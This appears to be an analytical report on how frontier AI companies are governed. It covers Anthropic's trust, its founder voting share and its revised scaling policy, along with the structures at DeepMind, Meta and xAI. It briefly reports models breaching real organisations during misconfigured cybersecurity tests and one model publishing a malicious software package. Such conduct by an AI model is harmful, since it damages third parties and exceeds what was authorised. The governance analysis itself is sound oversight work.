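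Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events, and did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They might, for example, make sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company. This gives them time to object to those actions, or to warn directors that they might lose their seats, but not the power to veto them.

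The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. The written terms are generous, but the trustees, like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can only request what they know or suspect exists.

The public cannot take the trustees to court. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal instead of particular people, so it lacks the beneficiaries who can sue neglectful trustees in most trusts. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees must see that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests against the public's interests. A large investor could therefore in principle sue them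 for neglecting profit, but nobody outside the company and its stockholders appears to have a matching right to sue over safety. At OpenAI, by contrast, California's attorney general can enforce the safety commitments.

### The four trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year. One of them was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation two years later. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They receive pay for their time but hold no shares in the company, according to Quartz (2026). After the latest known appointment, in July 2026, the trustees were:

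- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, a global health leader and the only one of the original five still serving.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic noted his earlier work at the National Security Council and the State Department.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.
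- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

The prospectus still provides for five trustees, and Quartz called Bernanke the fourth member, so one seat is probably vacant. However, Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust in mid-2026, listed only three trustees and omitted Cuéllar.

None of the four trustees specializes in technical AI safety, although Anthropic named AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise in 2023. Kingston thinks they represent foreign policy and economic disruption well and the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning about that danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing that contains the prospectus, Mowshowitz similarly calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

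This matters less than it would on a committee that approves releases, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors. A former central banker probably knows a good deal about judging people and withstanding political pressure. But someone has to notice when a reassuring safety report is wrong. If the trustees can't do that themselves, they need to choose directors who can, or use their right to company resources to hire experts.

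### From one seat to a majority

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. On 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. The board then had seven members, so the trust must have chosen at least four. In its earlier announcements, Anthropic had credited the trust with choosing Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

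Anthropic did not make clear who the fourth was. Kingston first assumed it was Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House who had joined in February, although the announcement of his appointment had not mentioned the trust. After another forum member commented, Kingston decided Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others.

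If Kingston's second explanation is right, the trust had put only three outsiders on a board of seven. A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei would then have needed support from either his sister or a director the trust had not chosen. The trust might be able to replace his sister, but only by starting a public fight.

Kreps left in May. By Kingston's count, three of the six remaining directors came from the trust, so it no longer had a majority. The trust kept its rights, because the prospectus allots it a majority of the authorised seats whether or not they are filled. But an empty seat has no vote, and the trust has sometimes been slow to fill vacancies, including those among its own trustees.

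As far as is publicly known, the trust has used its formal powers only to appoint directors and trustees, and has never removed a director. The appointments show that Anthropic kept the central promise of 2023 more than a year early. They provide little evidence of what would happen if the trustees and the founders disagreed, because nothing suggests that the founders opposed any of these directors.

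### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic created a single share, Class F, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

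Owners of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, share the other 49.9 per cent of the vote. The founders hold about 1.7 billion of these shares, judging by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so their combined vote is somewhat above 50.1 per cent. Those figures include some stock options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. The Class F percentage will not fall if Anthropic issues new shares or the founders sell their own stock.

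Anthropic warned investors that its founders' voting control could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. That is an advantage for the company's mission, because a bidder of the sort Hart and Zingales feared could buy every Class A share from outside investors and still not win a vote.

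The founders could also use their majority to protect a bad decision of their own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Dividing the vote among seven people is safer than giving it to one, because the chief executive can be outvoted. He and his sister need two of the other five to agree with them. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and most of them work under him, so he would lose only in an unusual disagreement.

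The arrangement ends once most of the founders have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he also thinks AI may have transformed the world long before then, in which case the current arrangement is the one that matters.

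### Who decides what

| Who | What they decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Who fills a majority of the board's seats, and who the next trustees are | Cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee |
| Founders (Class F) | Who fills the other seats, and most matters put to shareholders | Have no vote on the trust's directors |
| Employees (Class E) | A few special matters, voting alongside others | Have no say through these shares on ordinary matters |
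| Public investors (Class A) | Nothing by themselves on general matters | The founders can outvote them |
| Board of directors | Who runs the company, and its most important decisions | Most seats depend on the trust |
| Management | Daily business, including hiring | The board can replace it |

The division is less clear for the release of a dangerous model. In 2023 Anthropic expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to much more powerful AI, and it cited deploying a particular system as an example of a decision in which directors could weigh the public's interests. KSL's and Financial Express's accounts of the prospectus detail votes and board seats, but neither identifies anyone with the final say on such a release. Unless a special rule applies, the chief executive decides and the board can overrule him.

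Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL lists Narasimhan and Liddell as its members but does not report that they can block a release. Neither works for Anthropic, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before it can sell them. But two part-time directors without a background in AI will depend heavily on what the company's staff tell them. OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, and OpenAI promised the committee an approval right in writing.

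### Could the trust remove the chief executive?

In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that this is still true under the prospectus. But the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and if they refuse, the trust can replace the directors it chose. The trustees could therefore replace the chief executive indirectly, provided that the directors they chose agreed.

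When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she could imagine it happening.

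Hadfield seems to be right. A majority of Anthropic's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as suddenly as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and they might face the same revolt. Anthropic also depends on computers owned by two of its investors, Google and Amazon. It plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. With two large suppliers, it depends less on either than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023, but both might well side with the founders.

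Israel's answer makes more sense as a description of the people who would act. OpenAI's directors had no duty to investors, whereas Anthropic's must balance stockholders' interests against the mission, so they would probably hesitate longer before putting the company at risk. That caution reassures investors, but it also makes the board less likely to use its greatest power when it should.

### Changing the trust without its consent

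The security of the trust's right to elect directors depends on the rules for amending the trust. According to Morley and his colleagues, the 2023 documents allowed three kinds of amendment. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic described this last kind as a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. The required supermajority was to grow over time, but Anthropic did not say how large it was.

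An 85 per cent voting threshold for changes became known before the listing. Under it, anyone holding more than 15 per cent of the votes could block a change. If the same rule still applied and the Class F share counted towards it, the founders could veto any change with their 50.1 per cent, and outside investors, with at most 49.9 per cent, could never pass one alone. The founders would also need support to pass a change, amounting to another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of everybody else's votes.

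This calculation was too simple even for the old rules. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which checked the threshold against the source text in March 2026, found that since November 2024 it could be reached either with 85 per cent of stockholders' votes or by a route that included the consent of 75 per cent of the voting common stock held by the founders. An outside investor with 20 per cent could have stopped an amendment that relied on the 85 per cent rule, but not necessarily one the founders backed.

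The listing again changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now do so with the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on special matters but no claim on profits. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote and generally become Class A shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. An investor with more than 15 per cent of the company therefore may not have the veto over changes to the trust that the old threshold would suggest.

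Under these rules, the trust is strong against outside investors. It is weakest when the founders and staff both want to do something the trustees oppose. Anthropic's employees could join the founders in a lawful vote, rather than threaten mass resignation as OpenAI's employees had to do to defeat their board in November 2023.

The way employees get their votes may reduce the danger. According to Mowshowitz, Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that employees with equity want profits as much as investors do. An employee who has pledged shares has less personal reason to put the share price first, but may still want the charity to receive as much as possible. Employees may also trust the founders, as most of OpenAI's staff seem to have trusted Altman.

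### Is the trust powerless?

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the best-known case against the trust well before the listing. It noted that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have held enough shares to form one. Even if these investors never used this power, the trustees might avoid displeasing them. AI Lab Watch inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details would look bad.

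Several readers disagreed over the word "powerless". One argued that it would fit only if investors could easily overrule the trust, for example by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5 per cent. Another thought Anthropic might be keeping quiet because the trust was strong and investors who had just watched OpenAI nearly collapse would not want to hear that. A third defended the word by pointing to OpenAI's board, which had legal powers over Altman but was, in this reader's view, "effectively powerless".

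According to the prospectus, neither Amazon nor Google has an ordinary vote through its Class N shares, which answers the specific worry about them. The prospectus also makes it hard to call the trust legally powerless, because trustees who can replace most of the board have more formal power over Anthropic than any outside investor does.

But the general worry still applies, now to the founders and employees instead of the investors. Trustees who expect to lose a vote may avoid provoking one. This would be very hard to see from outside, because the trustees would make the same uncontroversial appointments whether they agreed with the founders or feared them. Anthropic could help by publishing when the trustees received notice of a major decision, what they advised and whether the company followed the advice.

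### Choosing one's own overseers

The founders also have some influence over who serves on the trust and the board. Quartz reports that trustees are selected independently of Anthropic's management and investors, but Morley and his colleagues write that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. Consultation is useful if an executive knows something damaging about a candidate. It also lets Dario Amodei comment on the people who will choose his supervisors, and trustees who work with him regularly may not want to appoint somebody he dislikes.

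Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and it exempts such companies from several requirements for independent directors. Anthropic is using one exemption, for its nominating and corporate governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the chair of the board. All members of the audit and compensation committees are independent, as is most of the board, according to Financial Express.

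It is odd that a trust meant to keep the board independent entitles the company to a less independent committee. The practical effect may be small, because the trust has the final say on its own directors and the founders already have enough votes to fill the other seats. But a nominating committee normally finds and vets candidates, and part-time trustees could easily come to rely on its suggestions. Anthropic would have given up very little by choosing an independent director for the seat.

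Shielding Anthropic from investors has not satisfied everyone who worries about the profit motive. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift, signed a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and objected, among other things, to its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate.

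## Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it replaced this with a much narrower promise that depends largely on what its rivals do. Both promises are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that Anthropic writes, interprets and amends itself. The policy's history is therefore a good test of whether a company can bind itself with a rule it can change.

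### The promise of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required certain safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic became able to scale up its models faster than it could meet those requirements, it would pause the scaling or delay new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

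Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat its models as safer just because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

Anthropic loosened some of these commitments well before 2026. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to design the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May, it stopped requiring protection at level 3 against theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that a handful of such employees made little difference to the dangers level 3 was meant to address. That may be true, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, in the same month it first applied its level 3 safeguards.

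Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed level 3 security and that security wasn't in place. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So at least nine months before the rewrite, the policy again allowed the excuse Anthropic had rejected in 2023.

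### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as level 3 against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations on its own.

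The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
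| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not have a significant lead, and its promise to match the others no longer applies if even one of them is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back the most in such a race, which is also when the public would probably need it the most.

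The definition of "highly capable" also matters, and Anthropic has changed it twice since February. Under version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If AI made research twice as fast but other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed the same, this would not count as a doubling.

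Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. That definition is sensible, but it means the company could automate a large share of its research before any promise to delay applied.

### Who had to agree

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced these approval and consultation requirements in 2023, so the rewrite didn't weaken them. The trustees could object to version 3.0 but could not veto it.

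Anthropic announced the new version without describing the directors' vote or the trustees' advice. The trust's appointees were probably still a minority of the board then, since Anthropic did not announce their majority until April.

The chief executive and the scaling officer also decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. Under the 2025 policy, if they judged the level 3 safeguards sufficient, they had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. Under version 3.0, they approve a regular risk report and then share it promptly.

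An exception applies when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway. Both the board and the trust must then approve the report, which gives the trustees a veto they did not have under the 2025 policy.

However, the chief executive and the scaling officer presumably decide how large a part the argument played. The board could also delete the requirement after consulting the trustees, without needing their consent. The trustees could threaten to replace the directors they chose, but that would be a much bigger step than refusing to approve a report. Anthropic could fix this by requiring the trust's consent for any amendment that weakens the trust's role.

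### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three new duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work, publish regular Risk Reports, and in some cases submit those reports to outside review.

The roadmap's goals are public but not binding. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two goals, by launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal study of its data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and Anthropic replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

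Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the models it has released and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the dangers. This is more informative than a list of test results, especially for internal models, which outsiders rarely hear about. But Anthropic does not have to wait for the next report to release a model. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a separate analysis.

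Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its current models did not require such a review, though it was running pilots. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential information.

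The company has amended the policy four times since February, and some of the changes strengthened it. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Trustees who are not AI safety specialists can now get an expert opinion that management did not commission. In July, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 people instead. The change was meant to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but it also means fewer employees can notice when a redaction hides something important.

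### The case for giving up the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, not on any one of them. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses access to the best models, which weakens its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

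Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that was not enough to show that they were dangerous. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

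Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and openly weakening the promise was indeed the better choice.

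One weakness of the argument is that every developer can use it. Five companies could each point to the other four and conclude that their own contribution to the danger was small, even if the total was unacceptable. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, but admitting a risk does not reduce it. The argument also assumes that Anthropic would stay more careful than its rivals, which racing against them makes harder.

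### Was it ever a constraint?

Critics reply that a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and that a company free to drop the promise as that moment approaches was never really bound by it. The 2023 footnote strengthens this criticism because it shows that Anthropic had considered competition when it made the promise. Anthropic therefore can't easily say it failed to foresee careless rivals.

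The policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and the company did put its level 3 safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The rule seems to have worked while complying didn't require large sacrifices. It made safety work a condition of launching a model, which gave employees a reason to finish that work on time.

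The policy could not hold the company to a pause that its leaders no longer believed in. To change the policy, they needed a board vote, a conversation with the trustees and a public explanation. These steps make a quiet or impulsive change harder, but they are not a great obstacle when the chief executive and the board agree. OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to get out of because OpenAI cannot end it alone.

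### Two companies and a pause

An example shows why a company might race even if it would prefer that everyone stopped. Suppose companies A and B each decide every month whether to pause or continue. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company cares about that month, including safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
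| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Now suppose that each company can check whether the other has stopped, and that B will pause for as long as A does. If A secretly continues and B notices after a month, A gets 4 for the first month and 1 for each of the next 11, or 15 over the year. A would have got 36 by keeping its word. If B takes *n* months to notice, A gets 4*n* + (12 − *n*), or 12 + 3*n*, from cheating. That total doesn't reach 36 until *n* is 8, so on these numbers even fairly slow inspections would make cheating unprofitable.

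This result might not hold in two cases. If both companies know when the pause will end, each can gain by cheating shortly before that date, when the other has no time to respond. And if a few months' head start decides the race, the cheater gains far more than 4 a month and B responds too late, so inspections would have to be much faster.

A company more afraid of an accident might value racing ahead alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then want to pause whenever its rival did, and would only need to be sure that the rival had stopped. This is close to Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence of them. The promise may never apply if Anthropic has no way to get that evidence.

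### Anthropic's own pause

Anthropic stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, though its policy no longer included a general promise to pause. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

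Anthropic halted the cybersecurity evaluations that outside parties ran for it. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It described both measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In mid-August, it had argued that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. The two positions are compatible if the pause affected only the riskiest parts of training, but the pause was much narrower than the pause in scaling that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

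Nothing in the table of conditional promises seems to have required the pause. The policy does allow one, because since April it has stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. The company called this a clarification of a freedom it already had. The summer's events are therefore evidence that Anthropic's leaders will stop dangerous work when their own models have caused harm and the delay is fairly short, but weak evidence about whether they would accept a long pause that let a competitor overtake them.

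### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay that treated the speed of development as an industry-wide problem. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators and coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It did not make the same unconditional commitment to slow down, which fits the reasoning behind version 3.0.

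Altman endorsed the essay and matched the promise on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted mainly on the proposal for evaluators. OpenAI also paused training again and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it made those decisions alone, without knowing whether its competitors were as careful.

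METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other had stopped. Its current access at OpenAI would not be enough, because it covers only the largest reinforcement learning run and OpenAI could continue work outside that run. The companies would also have to let METR tell a competitor what it saw, and agree in advance on what each would do if the other resumed.

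## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI under ordinary corporate control

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. As in most companies, managers answer to directors and directors answer to shareholders, and nobody in that chain holds power on the public's behalf. These three companies are therefore the closest available comparison for the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind tried for years to get a similar structure but did not get one.

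### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its managers later negotiated with Google for more independence. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, says they suggested options including a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They reportedly believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021.

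DeepMind's managers had little bargaining power because the founders had already sold the company to Google, which also funded it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic designed their governance structures before raising most of their money, so investors had to accept the terms or not invest.

DeepMind got a review board instead of independence, and most of its members were senior Google executives. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company was proud to continue its mission with "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

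But a parent company can take back autonomy it granted only informally. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. On 5 August 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Google did not appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers quoted in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) thought DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

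The reorganisation came while Google was under commercial pressure. It had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and employees described working 60-hour weeks to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai may have had good business reasons for wanting closer control, but a separate legal structure might have forced him to get another body's consent before taking it.

### Who approves a Gemini release

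Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks. Google's staff build and test safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case. The company may release the model only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts that risk, but the main text of the framework doesn't name this body.

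Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific. It states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so this forum is presumably the body the framework means. Google has several other councils, but their published roles are advisory:

- The Responsibility and Safety Council compares projects with Google's AI Principles and advises research and product teams. Its co-chairs are DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.
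- The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures, as Google DeepMind (2025) describes it.
- The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, and makes recommendations to both groups on long-term questions.

Only the Launch Review forum meets the definition of a check, and outsiders know too little about it to judge its independence. *Progress Report* doesn't list the forum's members or explain whether one objection is enough to stop a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, similarly criticizes the framework for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. In an ordinary company, such a dispute would go to the chief executive. Unless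 Google has a private rule against it, Pichai can probably allow a release the forum rejected or stop one it approved.

The approval requirement also does not cover all internal work. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human oversight, Google needs approval for high-risk internal use as well as for release. But for models whose danger is misuse, such as hacking, it needs approval only for external deployment. The main condition on further training is adequate security for the model's weights. A research model could therefore be as good at hacking as the one that attacked Hugging Face without needing the forum's approval for internal use, though it might need approval if it was also good at evading oversight.

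Before Google launched Gemini 3, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other outside evaluators, but none of them appears to have had a veto over the launch.

Some employees have tried to gain more influence through a union. In May 2026, after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon, a group of DeepMind's London staff began the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI developer, according to Nolan. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A recognised union would normally bargain over pay and conditions, not over whether a model is safe to release.

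### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta has independent directors and annual shareholder votes, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chairman and chief executive, can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns, carry ten. In recent years he has owned about 13 per cent of the company and controlled about 61 per cent of the votes.

Meta's shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg hold 39 per cent of the votes, so even together they could not elect new directors to block a dangerous model if he objected. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and those proposals fail for the same reason. Zuckerberg could also use his votes alone to replace any directors who dismissed him as chief executive, whereas OpenAI's staff needed hundreds of signatures and Microsoft's help to defeat their board in 2023. Anthropic's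 founders also have a majority on most matters, but they have to agree among themselves and cannot choose the directors whom the trust elects.

Courts limit Zuckerberg's control of Meta mainly where his interests conflict with those of other shareholders, who can sue if he uses that control to enrich himself at their expense. A reckless model release would hurt him along with the other shareholders, so a court would normally treat it as a business decision and defer to the company.

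Meta nevertheless delayed one of its Muse models in 2026, and Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns. If that was the real reason, a controlling owner gave up some commercial advantage even though nobody at Meta could have forced him to.

But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while playing down the need for an industry-wide slowdown, so he had reason to describe it favourably. Companies also delay models that aren't good enough. DeepMind engineers, for example, blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on Google's failure to prioritise coding. Outsiders would need to see Meta's test results to know how much safety mattered in its decision. Even if safety was the only reason, the delay depended on Zuckerberg's judgment, so it would tell us little about what Meta would do if he thought a risky release was worthwhile.

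### Is one owner quicker to stop?

Some people might prefer Zuckerberg's position to a system of boards and committees. He can stop a training run with one instruction, without having to persuade other directors, and he can accept a large loss without worrying that investors will replace him. If something goes wrong, everyone knows who was responsible. OpenAI's board, by contrast, was divided in 2023 and gave way within days.

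This argument is strongest for long and expensive pauses. An ordinary chief executive can also order an immediate stop, as OpenAI's leadership seems to have done in 2026. But if the pause lasted for months, the board or investors might dismiss the executive or force a restart. Zuckerberg could sustain a pause for much longer, although employees might leave for a competitor.

However, a divided board can still block a release if the company needs its approval beforehand, because a deadlocked board can't give approval. Division favours the release only when the chief executive can go ahead unless a majority overrules him. Companies could therefore deal with much of the problem by requiring board approval before a release.

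A single owner has to learn about a danger in time to stop the work, and employees may be reluctant to bring bad news to someone nobody can overrule. The owner can stop work without asking anyone, but can also restart it the same way. This system works well when the owner is cautious and well informed, but nobody else can correct the owner's mistakes.

### xAI gives up its public purpose

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, similar to Delaware's public benefit corporations. Its public purpose was to advance humanity's understanding of the universe. xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its own public mission.

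xAI made the change so quietly that many outsiders missed it. In spring 2025, Fan and Nguyen still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose novel structures reflected concerns about AI safety. The legal loss may have been small, since the form binds directors only loosely. But xAI showed how easily a company can abandon the form if its owners agree. OpenAI spent about a year negotiating its restructuring with two attorneys general because a charity controlled it. xAI had no charity above it, and as far as is publicly known, nobody outside the company had to consent.

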